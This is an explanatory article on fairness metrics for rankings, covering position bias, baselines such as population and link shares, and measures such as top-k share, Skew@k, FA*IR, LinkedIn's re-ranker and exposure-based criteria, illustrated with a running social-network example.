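# Fairness metrics for rankings, and whether a ranking should reproduce or correct an existing inequality

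## Rankings, attention and baselines

A ranking orders people or things, usually from the most to the least suitable for some purpose. Search engines rank web pages, recruiting software ranks job candidates, and social networks rank accounts that a user might want to follow. Readers look mostly at the top of such lists, so a ranking distributes attention very unevenly. Fairness metrics for rankings measure how places in a list, or the attention that comes with them, are divided between individuals or between groups, such as women and men or an ethnic minority and the majority. Each metric compares that division with one that somebody considers fair. People disagree about which division is fair, especially when an inequality existed before the ranking. For example, if a minority has fewer links in a social network than its size would suggest, a ranking can reproduce the shortfall or reduce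 it.

Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, trace the concern with fairness in rankings to writing from around 2000 on the political and moral values in search engines, and to a 2002 metric by Mowshowitz and Kawaguchi that measures how far a search engine's results depart from an ideal. The group criteria now in use mostly date from 2017 and after.

### Scores, order and the top k

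*Fairness in Ranking*, a survey by Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022), explains the basic terms using the example of a university admissions office. Eight applicants each have three marks from 1 to 5, for school grades, a verbal test and a mathematics test. The office adds each applicant's marks into a score and sorts the applicants by it, from 14 points down to 4. It will interview only the first four, which researchers call the top k, here with k equal to 4. Often a program learns the scoring formula from past cases, such as the results of earlier students, and then scores new candidates.

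Only one candidate can hold each place in a ranking, so moving one person up moves another down, and one of two equally able applicants must be placed above the other. Small differences in score can therefore have large consequences. Suppose four of eight applicants are women, but three of the four who get an interview are men. The man in fourth place has 10 points, and the next woman in line has 8. Swapping them would give women and men two interviews each, and would lower the combined score of the four interviewees from 47 to 45.

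### Why the top places get the attention

*Antitrust* (2017), the European Commission's press release on its €2.42 billion fine against Google, reports that the first ordinary search result gets about 35% of all clicks on such results. The ten results on the first page get about 95%, and the first result on the second page gets about 1%. Some of this gap must reflect quality, since a good search engine puts the most useful page first. But the Commission also reported that moving the first result to third place cuts its clicks by about half, even though the page is just as useful there.

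A cleaner test comes from a weekly email that the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organisation, sends to more than 23,000 subscribers, listing about twenty new economics papers. The order depends on when staff finish processing each paper, so it is effectively random with respect to quality. Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues found in *It's Good to Be First* that first place brought a paper 33% more views, about 30% more downloads and 27% more citations. The effect on citations is surprising because they come from specialists, long after the email. Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems*, studied ten million article recommendations, some of them shuffled at random, and the top places again drew more clicks whichever article was in them.

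Researchers call this tendency position bias. Models of it simplify the behaviour. For example, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, assume that a higher place never brings less attention than a lower one, but in the email study the last paper also got some extra views and downloads.

The Commission's click shares also predate the AI-written summaries that Google now shows above many result lists. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* draws on the browsing data of 900 US adults. As reported in The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*, people clicked an ordinary result in 8% of searches with a summary and 15% of searches without one. Results under a summary get less attention overall, but these figures don't show how the remaining attention is divided between the first place and the tenth.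 AI shopping agents also have a position bias: Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) found in *A Cue's Hidden Price* that they favour whichever of two products they are shown first, and in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) an instruction to ignore position did not remove the effect.

### Who a ranking affects

People who are ranked, or whose work is ranked, have the most obvious stake in the ranking, because a high place can bring them a job, a sale or a reader. They are also the most passive party. Ekstrand and colleagues observe that a searcher can ask for another set of results, while a candidate appears only when someone runs a suitable search.

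People who use search engines benefit from good results, and they also learn from what they see. *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) found that changing the mix of women and men in image results for an occupation can shift people's beliefs about the real mix. It also found that people give higher ratings to results that fit the stereotype, so a search engine optimized for user satisfaction may drift towards the stereotype.

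Rankings can also affect third parties, who neither search nor appear on the list. Ekstrand and colleagues mention the drivers of a food delivery service, whose work depends on which restaurants the app recommends, and the residents of a quiet street that a navigation app has started sending traffic down.

What a criterion should demand depends on which of these people it is meant to protect. A musician may do well enough if her songs rank high on some listeners' lists and low on others', because her exposure adds up over time. Averaging across lists helps much less if the concern is what searchers come to believe, since a person who sees an all-male page of results doesn't see the balanced page that someone else got.

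### The three parts of a group criterion

Kırnap, Diaz and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of Fair Ranking Metrics with Incomplete Judgments*, break a group criterion for rankings into three computations:

1. Measure the share that the group has in the ranking.
2. Set a target share, the share that the group ought to have.
3. Compare the two.

Two measures are commonly used to describe how a group fares in a ranking. The first is the group's share of the top k places. The second is the group's exposure, which is the sum of the position weights of the places it holds. A position weight represents the attention a place is likely to get.

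For the third part, Kırnap and colleagues consider four ways to compare the two shares: the plain difference, the absolute difference, the squared difference, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The plain difference is informative only for one group at a time, because with two groups one group's surplus equals the other's shortfall and the differences always sum to zero. The absolute and squared differences treat a surplus and a shortfall the same way. *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* (2020) notes that two families of exposure metrics also do this, so they count any departure from the target as unfair, whichever group gains.

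These two parts are mainly technical. Evidence about how people read lists bears directly on the position weights. Choosing the comparison involves some judgement, for instance about whether a surplus for a disadvantaged group should count as a fault, but an auditor can report several comparisons side by side to show what changes.

The target share is a moral choice that data about the list cannot settle. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, give an example from outside rankings. They asked each of six language models thirty times to invent a chief executive in the United States, and between 77% and 100% of each model's characters were women. Women are 33.0% of current US chief executives and 49.8% of the resident population, and an equal split would give them 50%. The models overshoot all three figures, but by much more when compared with current chief executives.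 In the same paper's tests on race, religion and sexual orientation, replacing population shares with equal shares for every category changed the score of a typical test case by 0.28 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the model, even though the models' outputs stayed the same.

Zheng and colleagues argue that accuracy cannot settle whether a ranking should reproduce or correct an existing inequality. Workforce statistics may accurately record who holds a job, but that leaves open whether a ranking should follow them. Li and colleagues point out that the choice of target can even change which recommender system comes out as fairer. Zehlike and colleagues write that fairness is "never purely technical". In *Fairness in Ranking*, a later tutorial, Stoyanovich, Zehlike and Yang (2023) add that decision makers' choice of fairness requirement depends on the values they want to put into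 practice.

### Candidate baselines

A target share usually starts from a baseline, which is an existing distribution against which one compares the ranking. The candidates that matter most for rankings are these:

- Equal shares: every group gets the same share whatever its size. Strictly speaking this is a stipulation and describes no existing distribution. It also depends on where one draws the lines between groups, since splitting one category in two raises the total that its members receive.
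- Population share: each group's visibility is proportional to its numbers, the principle that *hyperFA*IR* (2025) describes as demographic parity. The population may be a whole society or only the people in the database, and the two can differ a good deal.
- Share of the qualified pool: each group gets its share of the candidates who pass some bar, such as the applicants with the required degree or the documents relevant to a query.
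- Share of measured merit: this baseline also takes account of how good each candidate is. In the formulation of *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, a group that contributes 10% of the relevance to a request should receive about 10% of the exposure. Merit is usually known only through an estimate, and errors in the estimate pass into the baseline.
- Share of links: each group gets its share of the connections in a network, such as followers, friendships or citations. Many network rankings treat links as a sign of importance, so they start from this baseline even if nobody has chosen it.

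Baselines also go out of date. Women were 27% of US chief executives in a comparison published in 2015 and 33.0% in the figures Zheng and colleagues use.

### Reproducing, correcting and amplifying

Three verbs describe what a ranking can do with a baseline. Defining them requires a measure of inequality. The simplest is the gap between a group's share of something (places, exposure, links, jobs) and its share of the people concerned.

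A ranking reproduces, or mirrors, a baseline when it gives each group the same share as the baseline does. It corrects an unequal baseline when its maker deliberately makes the gap between groups smaller than it is in the baseline. A gap that narrows by chance does not count as a correction. A ranking amplifies the inequality when its gap is larger than the baseline's, whether or not anyone intended this.

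According to *Who's a CEO?* (2015), a University of Washington press release on a study of image results, women made up 11% of the people in the results for "CEO" but 27% of US chief executives. The results therefore amplified the inequality in the workforce. For nearly half of the occupations studied, women's share of the image results was within five percentage points of their share of the workforce, so the results came close to reproducing the workforce's gender balance.

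Whether a ranking reproduces, corrects or amplifies an inequality depends on the baseline. If 27% of the people in the image results for "CEO" had been women, the results would have reproduced the inequality among actual CEOs. Compared with the general population, which is about half women, the same results would have amplified inequality.

### A running example

Suppose a social network has 1,000 people, of whom 200 belong to a minority. Each link joins two people, so it has two ends. The minority makes up 20% of the people but has only about 10.5% of the link ends, because of how such networks grow. Its members therefore have, on average, a little less than half as many links as members of the majority. The network shows its users a list of ten accounts to follow, with members of the minority in places 6 and 10.

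| Measure | Minority's share of the list | Baseline: share of people (20%) | Baseline: share of links (10.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 20% | Reproduces | Smaller gap than in the links: corrects, if intended |
| Exposure | about 14% | Amplifies | Somewhat smaller gap than in the links: corrects in part, if intended |

The minority's share of exposure is lower than its share of places because both minority members are in the lower half of the list, where the position weights are small. An auditor who counts places and uses the population as the baseline will find nothing wrong with the list, but one who measures exposure will find the minority about six points short. If the baseline is the share of links, the minority is ahead on both measures, which some people would welcome and others would call a distortion of what the network's members chose for themselves. If the target is equal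 shares for the two groups, the minority is far short on both measures. The qualified pool and measured merit cannot be used as baselines here because the example doesn't include an estimate of which of the 1,000 people are worth following.

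## Representation in the top places

The simplest group criterion for a ranking compares a group's share of the top k places with a target share, usually the group's share of all candidates. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) expresses the same idea as a difference in selection rates, meaning the fraction of each group that reaches the top k. In the running example, 2 of the 200 minority members and 8 of the 800 majority members reach the top ten, so both rates are 1% and the difference is zero.

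For an employer who interviews exactly ten people, this comparison is enough, because it makes no difference who was third and who was ninth. Where higher places get more attention, the order matters, but the top-k share ignores the order within the k. The two minority members would have a 20% share whether they stood in places 1 and 2 or in places 9 and 10. The share also depends on the choice of k. In a search for economists on XING, a job platform used mostly in German-speaking countries, women held 10% of the first ten places and 27% of the first forty (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017, *FA\*IR*).

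*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) reports a hiring audit in which measuring only who is in the top k missed changes in order. Language models wrote CVs for 100 fictitious candidates, and variants that differed only in a signal such as gender, age or disability. The CVs were then ranked against job descriptions. For every variant, changes in who stayed in the top k were within the audit's tolerance. Two measures that account for order, including the average number of places a candidate moved, gave borderline results. One of these results came from the neutral CVs, which carry no demographic signal, so part of the movement is probably noise.

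### Counting at several cut-offs

Yang and Stoyanovich (2016), in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, repeat the count at places 10, 20, 30 and so on. At each cut-off i they take the gap between the group's share so far and its share of the population, and divide it by a logarithm so that early gaps weigh more:

rND = (1/Z) × the sum, over i = 10, 20, 30 …, of |share of the first i places − share of the population| / log₂ i

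Z is the largest total possible for a list of that length and a group of that size, so the score runs from 0 (parity at every cut-off) to 1. Yang and Stoyanovich tested the measure on artificial rankings of 1,000 people with 200 in the protected group, as in the running example. The score was lowest when their generator picked a protected person with probability 0.2 at each place.

The score depends on how the shares are compared. In a test that ranked criminal defendants by number of prior arrests and compared racial groups, the plain difference gave a score of 0.23 and the Kullback–Leibler version gave 0.04. A third version, based on the ratio between the two groups, gives meaningless values when the protected group is the majority.

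*Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* calls these measures prefix fairness, a prefix being the first i places of a list. If the gap is measured only at every tenth place, the example list has one prefix with a gap of zero, so it gets a perfect score and the order within the ten places is still ignored. *Assessing Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results Using Ranking Fairness Metrics* (2020) therefore measures the gap at every place. The minority's share of the example list is 0% through place 5, 17% at place 6, 11% at place 9 and 20% at place 10. With a weight of 1/log₂(i + 1) on each place, the average gap from the 20% target is about 15 percentage points. It would be 18 points if the two minority members were in places 9 and 10.

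No arrangement can bring the average gap to zero, because only one person holds first place, so the minority's share there is either 0% or 100%. The smallest possible average gap is about 10 points, with the two minority members in positions 3 and 8. An auditor of short lists should therefore compare a score with the best attainable one.

### Skew@k

*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019), a paper from LinkedIn, defines Skew@k as the natural logarithm of the ratio of a group's share of the top k results to its target share. A value of 0 means the group has exactly its target share. The logarithm treats ratios symmetrically, so a group with twice its target share gets +0.69 and a group with half its target share gets −0.69.

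On the running list, the minority's Skew@10 against the population is ln(0.20/0.20) = 0. Against the links it is ln(0.20/0.105), or about 0.64, because the minority's share of the top 10 is 1.9 times its share of the links. MinSkew@k is the lowest skew of any group, so MinSkew@10 against the links is the majority's skew of −0.11, and the majority counts as the disadvantaged group by this measure.

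Skew@k has the same limitation as the share it is built on, and it can change abruptly on short lists. Measured against the population, the minority's skew is −0.59 at place 9 and 0 at place 10. At place 5 it is undefined because it requires the logarithm of zero, so a program must handle that case separately. Geyik and colleagues also propose NDKL, which adds up discounted Kullback–Leibler divergences at every place. It covers the whole list, but when two groups have equal targets, its value is the same whichever group is underrepresented. Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025), in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, warn that the logarithm also makes skew sensitive to errors in the target. If the minority's true share of links were 12% instead of 10.5%, its Skew@10 would fall from 0.64 to 0.51.

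### FA\*IR: a statistical test at every prefix

Even a fair process produces some gaps by chance. FA\*IR, the algorithm in the 2017 paper by Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, rejects a ranking only when the shortfall is too large to put down to luck. It works as follows:

1. The user chooses a minimum proportion p for the protected group, a list length k and a significance level α, which is the accepted risk of rejecting a fair ranking.
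2. A fair ranking is modelled as a series of weighted coin tosses. At each place the best remaining protected candidate goes in with probability p, and otherwise the best remaining candidate from the other group does.
3. For every prefix, the algorithm computes the probability that the coin would give as few protected candidates as the list has, or fewer. This is a binomial probability. The list fails if the probability is α or less at any prefix.
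4. The same calculation yields a table of the smallest number of protected candidates that passes at each place.

Suppose the target is 20% and the significance level is 0.1. The chance that the first n places contain no minority member is 0.8 to the power n. For ten places this is 10.7%, which is above 10%, so the table requires no minority members there. For eleven places it is 8.6%, so the first minority member must appear by place 11, and the second must appear by place 18. The running list passes, but a list of ten majority members would also pass.

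FA\*IR tests the first place, the first two places, and so on down the list, so a ranking of 100 places undergoes 100 tests. If each test uses significance level α, the risk that a fair ranking fails at least one is higher than α. Because the tests overlap (the first twenty places include the first ten), the usual correction for independent tests would be too strict. FA\*IR instead computes the exact overall risk and lowers the level of each test until that risk is α. *A Note on the Significance Adjustment for FA\*IR with Two Protected Groups* (2020) later improved the procedure.

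The corrected level for a target of 50% and an α of 0.1 is 0.031 on a list of 40 and 0.0084 on a list of 1,500. No corrected level gives the required overall risk for a target of 20% on lists of 40 or 100. A lower level also loosens each requirement. On a list of 1,000 with a target of 20%, the corrected level is 0.0115, and the first minority member need not appear until about place 20. The correction changes nothing for the running list, because no list of ten can fail a 20% target at a level of 0.1.

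If a ranking fails, FA\*IR rebuilds it from two queues, one for protected candidates and one for everyone else, each sorted by score. At each place, if the list has fewer protected candidates than the table requires, the algorithm adds the highest-scoring protected candidate left. Otherwise, it adds the highest-scoring candidate left in either queue.

If the target for the running list were 40%, the table would require one minority member by place 5 and two by place 9. The re-ranking would move the minority members from places 6 and 10 to places 5 and 9, and the people previously in places 5 and 9 would each drop one place. The order within each group never changes. In their survey, Zehlike and colleagues point out that this procedure assumes that differences in scores between groups result from the groups' different circumstances. Anyone who rejects that assumption will see some of the swaps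 as putting a weaker candidate ahead of a stronger one.

### The LinkedIn re-ranker

Recruiters use LinkedIn Recruiter to search for candidates among LinkedIn's members. Geyik and colleagues built a re-ranker for it with a stricter rule than FA\*IR's. For every k, the number of candidates from each group in the top k places must be at least the group's target share times k, rounded down, and at most the same product rounded up. Their algorithm, DetGreedy, fills the list from the top. If any groups are about to fall below their minimum, the algorithm takes the highest-scoring candidate from those groups. Otherwise it takes the highest-scoring candidate from the groups that have not reached their maximum.

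With a 20% target, the running list breaks this rule at place 5, where it should have one minority member. DetGreedy would swap the people in places 5 and 6 and leave the rest alone. The rule asks for much more than FA\*IR does:

| First places of the list | Minimum under FA\*IR (20% target, level 0.1, no correction) | Minimum under the LinkedIn rule (20% target) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 2 |
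| 20 | 2 | 4 |
| 50 | 6 | 10 |
| 100 | 15 | 20 |

For each search, LinkedIn counted the women and men among all members who met the recruiter's criteria and used that mix as the target. It inferred members' genders.

The company tested the re-ranker for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users. A random half saw re-ranked results, and the other half saw candidates in the order of their scores. The share of searches that met the minimum at every place rose from 33% to 95%. Average MinSkew@100 went from −0.259, meaning the worse-off gender had about 77% of its target, to −0.011, or about 99%. These gains are unsurprising, since the algorithm enforces the rule that the measures check. The more informative result is that the number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates answered positively did not change significantly, with both staying within 1%. These totals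 do not show whether women received more of the messages. LinkedIn then extended the re-ranker to all Recruiter users.

This target reproduces the proportions of the pool. If 20% of the members who match a search are women, the rule puts about 20% women at the top, even if past discrimination kept the pool at 20%. It corrects only the distortion that the ranker adds. Whether a ranking should do more is a separate question.

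LinkedIn's stated policy has since changed. MIT Technology Review (2021) still described the re-ranker as part of the service. In August 2022, LinkedIn added notifications that alert a recruiter when the gender mix of a talent pool is unbalanced (Thier, 2022, *Corporate America is still too male*). A year later, *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) made predictive parity the default for the company's models, with Recruiter's search among its examples. Predictive parity requires that candidates with the same score have the same chance of a good outcome, whatever their group, and it sets no minimum for any group's share. The paper classes the 2019 re-ranker separately, as a product measure aimed at equitable outcomes.

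Outsiders can't tell whether the rule is still in use. Behzad and colleagues could date it only to 2019, and say the system may have changed. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they collected results for 78 searches covering about 26,000 candidates. In the searches where they could retrieve nearly the whole pool, women were under-represented in the first 25 places almost every time, and the gap had nearly closed by about place 75 to 100.

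That pattern does not show whether LinkedIn still uses the rule. It could appear with the rule in force, because the rule rounds down and so allows a shortfall of almost one person however many top places are counted. That is up to 20 percentage points in the top 5 and 4 points in the top 25. If the model tends to score women lower, DetGreedy will keep them at the minimum in search after search. The pattern could also appear without the rule, since any ordering of a limited pool approaches the pool's mix further down. The auditors also had to infer gender from first names, and they used a cheaper version of Recruiter that hides some candidates.

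### Floors and exact shares

FA\*IR treats the target as a minimum, so a list of only minority members passes. This suits rules such as the Spanish law that at least 40% of the political candidates in larger voting districts must be women. Over many lists, a minimum tends to push a group's average share above the target, because it raises the group's share in lists that fall short and leaves the others unchanged. Geyik and colleagues added a maximum to protect the other groups. *Fairness in Aggregation* (2026) defines fairness with separate lower and upper limits for each group, which can be set to require a minimum, an exact share or a range.

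### Several groups, and groups that overlap

*Fair Top-k Ranking with multiple protected groups* (Zehlike, Sühr et al., 2022) shows why running FA\*IR once for each group isn't enough. In its example, loan applicants include young white people and older black people, both protected and each with a target of 30%. Each group's test requires one of its members by place 7, but only one person can have that place. Merging the two groups under a 60% target doesn't work either. If the scores are more biased against young people, the older black applicants fill the quota and the young white applicants end up below them. The paper replaces the coin in FA\*IR's test with a die that has one side for each group. People who belong to two groups, such as young black applicants, form a group of their own.

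DetGreedy always meets its minimums with up to three groups, but with four it can reach a position where two groups are both due a candidate. Geyik and colleagues offer an alternative that is slower to decide but always succeeds. When groups overlap, each additional group doubles the number of possible combinations, so the faster method in *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection* (2026) relies on there being few groups. Ten overlapping groups give 1,024 combinations, most of which would have a target close to zero on a list of ten.

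### Unknown group labels

All these methods require data on who belongs to which group. According to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026), LinkedIn has race or ethnicity data for only about 6% of its US members. These members volunteered the information, so they may differ from the rest. Behzad and colleagues used software to infer race from names, and it agreed with human annotators 65.5% of the time. With two categories, white and other, agreement was still only 72%.

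Labeling errors do more damage when the labels are used to change a ranking than when they are used to measure bias. If a program correctly labels 90% of each group in the running example of 1,000 people, it will label 260 people as minority members, 80 of whom belong to the majority. A floor for the minority will therefore often move up someone from the majority. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues accept deliberately noisy labels for measuring bias but decline to use them for changing scores, because they would knowingly give some people a wrong score.

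EU law can also make fairness hard to measure. He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026) explain in *Co-designing for Compliance* that EU data protection law prohibits processing data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation by default. The EU AI Act's exception for bias detection covers a system's development but not its monitoring after release. Job applicants' consent may not be valid, because they may feel unable to refuse. He, Baranowska and colleagues propose that an independent third party collect the data, and that the fairness measures be computed under encryption so that the employer never sees anyone's group label.

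### Very short lists and small pools

A small target may not guarantee the minority any place in a short list. If the target is the minority's 10.5% share of links, the LinkedIn rule requires no minority member until place 10, so a network that shows only five accounts at a time could leave the minority out of every list and still follow the rule.

FA\*IR's coin has the same odds at every place, as if the pool never ran out, which makes it inaccurate for small pools. Suppose an employer picks ten of twenty applicants and none of the four who belong to the minority. The coin gives this a probability of 10.7%, so the list passes at a level of 0.1. It should fail, because the true probability of missing all four in a random draw of ten is 4.3%. *hyperFA\*IR* replaces the coin with this kind of draw without replacement, which matters once the list includes more than about a tenth of the pool.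 The new test can also detect unfairness at the bottom of a ranking. In one cohort of university students, women were so over-represented that the lowest places contained only men, and the new test flagged the ranking as unfair while the coin model did not.

An auditor can test several short lists from a large pool together. The chance that two independent lists of ten both contain no minority member is about 1%, so together they would fail a test that each passes alone. This works only if the lists are independent. A network that recommends the same popular accounts to everyone produces copies of one list, which add no new evidence.

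## Exposure: the attention each place brings

Exposure is the sum of the position weights of the places that a person or a group holds. Unlike the top-k share, it counts first place and tenth place differently.

### Position weights

The most common choice is a logarithmic weight:

weight of place j = 1 / log₂(1 + j)

First place has a weight of 1, second place 0.63, third place 0.50 and tenth place 0.29. The ten weights in the running example sum to 4.54. The two minority members, in places 6 and 10, have weights of 0.356 and 0.289, which sum to 0.645. The minority therefore gets 14.2% of the exposure although it has 20% of the places.

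Researchers took this formula from a standard measure of search quality. *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues, 2023) adopts it because it declines smoothly and has convenient mathematical properties, but these don't show that it matches what readers do. The formula gives place 11 a weight of 0.28, roughly ten times what the European Commission's click shares for Google suggest, and the lower quality of later results probably explains only part of the difference.

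With geometric decay, the reader goes on from each place to the next with a fixed probability, often called patience. If patience is 0.8, 80% of readers reach the second place, 64% the third and 13% the tenth.

In other models, readers stop once they are satisfied, so the attention a place gets depends on the results above it. Only 20% of readers look at the second result if the first satisfies 80% of them, but 90% look if the first satisfies 10%. *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (2026) describes several of these models and adds one in which readers know that a high place is a sign of relevance and choose how far down to look.

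The choice of weights matters a good deal for the running list:

| Assumed attention | Weight of place 6 | Weight of place 10 | Minority's share of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all ten places | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| Geometric, patience 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 15.0% |
| Logarithmic | 0.36 | 0.29 | 14.2% |
| Geometric, patience 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 10.3% |
| Geometric, patience 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 1.7% |

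If the baseline is the population, the auditor's conclusion barely depends on the weights. However far down the list one counts, the minority holds at most a fifth of the places, so no set of weights that decreases down the list can give it more than 20% of the exposure. If the baseline is the minority's 10.5% share of links, the conclusion can change with the weights. The minority gets more than 10.5% of the exposure under logarithmic weights and slightly less when patience is 0.8. Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation*, found the same thing in simulated audits, where one fixed list could look biased for or against a protected group depending on how readers spread their attention. They recommend fitting the weights to the service, since people look at more items in a social media feed than on a page of search results.

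### Equal exposure between groups

The simplest exposure criterion requires the average exposure per person to be the same in every group. Auditors check the difference between two groups' averages, which should be 0, or their ratio, which should be 1. In the running example, the minority's total exposure of 0.645 averages 0.0032 per person across 200 people, and the majority's 3.898 averages 0.0049 across 800. The ratio is 0.66, so an average minority member gets about a third less exposure than an average majority member.

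The result can depend on whom the auditor counts. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, average over the people being ranked, while Schumacher and colleagues average over everyone in the group, including those who never made the list. Both methods give 0.66 here because the list has the same mix as the network. If the list instead had only one minority member, in first place, averaging over the ten people listed would give the minority 2.5 times the majority's average exposure. Averaging over the network would give it 1.13 times, which seems more accurate because 199 of the minority's 200 members would get no exposure.

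Sapiezynski and colleagues compare shares instead of averages. They calculate the group's share of all the exposure, weighted by attention, and measure its distance from a target share. If the target is the group's share of the population, this is the same as requiring equal averages, because a group with 20% of the people and 20% of the exposure has the same average exposure as everyone else. The advantage of shares is that the auditor can use any other target, such as the 10.5% share of links.

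### Six applicants

Singh and Joachims use an example to show how a ranking can magnify a difference. A website shows employers six applicants for a software engineering job. The three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. A score of 0.77 means 77% of the employers who run this search would find the applicant relevant.

If the website sorts by relevance, the men take the first three places. Their average exposure is 0.71, and the women's is 0.39. A gap of 0.03 in average relevance, or about 4%, leads to a 45% gap in exposure. Singh and Joachims write that the women get 30% less, which is close to the gap between the two groups' shares of total exposure, 64% and 36%. They also point out that the relevance gap might exist only because 3% of employers are biased against women, though their method does not try to correct for that.

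Sorting by relevance is nevertheless the best policy for the employers. Researchers call this the Probability Ranking Principle, and it gives the highest possible score on any measure that multiplies each applicant's relevance by a weight that decreases down the ranking. Singh and Joachims question whether the employers' benefit should be the only goal when the items are people who need work.

### Why one fixed list is not enough

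When two candidates are equally good, one still has to be ranked first, and under logarithmic weights the one ranked second gets 37% less exposure. If the system shows everyone the same list, the second candidate has that disadvantage every time.

Groups have the same problem, since no fixed order of the six applicants in the example gives the two groups equal exposure. The weights sum to 3.30, so equal exposure would give each group 1.65. But whichever group has first place gets at least 1.74, even if its other two members are in the last two places.

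A stochastic ranking solves this by drawing the order at random from a chosen distribution. *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026) defines a person's exposure as the sum of the position weights they might get, each multiplied by its probability. If a coin toss decides which of two equally good candidates ranks first and which ranks second, each has an exposure of 0.815. For the six applicants, the website could alternate men and women down the list, starting with a man half the time and a woman the other half. Each group's average exposure would be 0.55. The list's usefulness to employers, which is the sum of each applicant's relevance times their position weight, would fall by only 0.4%.

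Singh and Joachims give a general procedure for finding the best lottery:

1. Make a table with a row for each candidate and a column for each place. Each cell holds the probability that the candidate gets that place, so every row and every column adds up to 1.
2. Find the probabilities that make the list as useful as possible on average while meeting the fairness condition. Standard software for linear programming can do this quickly, because usefulness and exposure are both weighted sums of the cells.
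3. Turn the table into a lottery over fixed lists. A mathematical result, the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, guarantees that such a lottery exists. For six candidates it needs at most 26 lists.
4. Draw one list for each reader. The draw can depend on the reader's identity, so that someone who repeats a search sees the same order.

Singh and Joachims's own solution for a version of the six-applicant example also reduced usefulness by about 0.4%. The loss is small because the applicants' scores are nearly equal. If the women's scores were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the procedure would produce the same lottery, since this criterion ignores relevance, and the list would lose about a fifth of its usefulness. Singh and Joachims therefore also define criteria that tie exposure to relevance.

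Instead of using a lottery, a system that produces many lists can keep a running total of each person's exposure and move up those who have fallen behind. *Fair ranking* (Patro, Porcaro and colleagues, 2022) describes several methods that add up exposure in this way.

Both approaches work better for people who appear in many lists, such as musicians, than for an applicant for a single vacancy. She gets only one draw, so the lottery gives her only a fair chance of a good place. Neither approach helps people whom the system never considers for the list. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026) cites evidence that exposure depends more on getting into the initial set of candidates than on the place within it, and that re-ranking is unlikely to make up fully for a biased initial set. In the running example, 198 of the 200 minority members get no exposure, and reordering the ten people listed would not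 change that.

### Inequality among individuals

Group averages can hide large differences between people. Singh and Joachims note that members of the same group can still have very unequal exposure under their group criteria. Two measures from economics are useful here.

The Gini coefficient is the average gap between two people's exposure, divided by twice the mean exposure. It is 0 if everyone has the same exposure and approaches 1 if one person has all of it. Among the ten people on the running list, it is 0.22. Among all 1,000 people in the network, it is 0.99, because 990 of them have no exposure. Reordering the ten would leave both figures unchanged, so the Gini coefficient does not show that the minority members are low on the list.

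No single list of ten could bring the coefficient for 1,000 people near 0. Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, identifies this as a common flaw in measures of fairness between individual items. Their best theoretical score may be impossible to achieve, as it is for the prefix measures on short lists.

The generalized entropy index (GEI) can separate inequality between groups from inequality within them. For N people,

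GEI(α) = 1 / (N × α × (α − 1)) × the sum, over all people, of [(exposure / average exposure)^α − 1]

The auditor chooses α. Low values give more weight to people with very little exposure, and high values to people with a great deal. At α = 0 and α = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so related formulas with logarithms replace it. The total is the sum of a between-group part and a within-group part. The between-group part is the inequality that would remain if everyone had their group's average exposure, and the within-group part is the rest.

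For the ten people on the running list, with α = 2, about 10% of the inequality is between the minority and the majority, and 90% is within the two groups. For all 1,000 people, the between-group part is the same size, but the total is so much larger that the share drops below 0.1%. The share is this small only because the gap between people who are on the list and people who are not is so large. The gap between the groups is still a third of the majority's average, so an auditor should not conclude that it is unimportant.

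Li and colleagues applied the index to recommender systems for video games, computer games and beers, measuring the exposure of the brands, publishers and breweries that supply them. They compared eight methods for making exposure fairer, and the best method sometimes depended on α. Among four methods that re-rank a finished list of beers, one did best at α = 0 and 0.5, another at α = 1 and a third at α = 2. On the video game data, one method lowered the Gini coefficient from 0.918 to 0.894 but raised GEI(0) from 9.5 to 13.2.

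That last result needs some care because GEI(0) depends heavily on how many suppliers never appear and on the size of a tiny amount that Li and colleagues add to everyone's exposure. They add it because GEI(0) is infinite if anyone has zero exposure. The split between groups also depends on how the auditor defines the groups. On the computer game data, suppliers' past popularity accounted for much more of the inequality than the size of their catalogues did.

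### Testing the measures

Schumacher and colleagues drew up thirteen properties that a group fairness measure might need and checked eleven measures against them. Ten lacked several. Some of the failures matter more than others, and an auditor can avoid some of them.

A random order of equally good candidates should count as fair on average. The exposure ratio fails this test. Suppose two equally good candidates, one from each group, are equally likely to be ranked in either order. The ratio of the protected candidate's exposure to the other's is 0.63 in one order and 1.58 in the other, so it averages 1.11 instead of 1. An auditor who averaged the ratio over many such lists would conclude that the protected group received 11% more exposure. The exposure difference passes because it averages 0.

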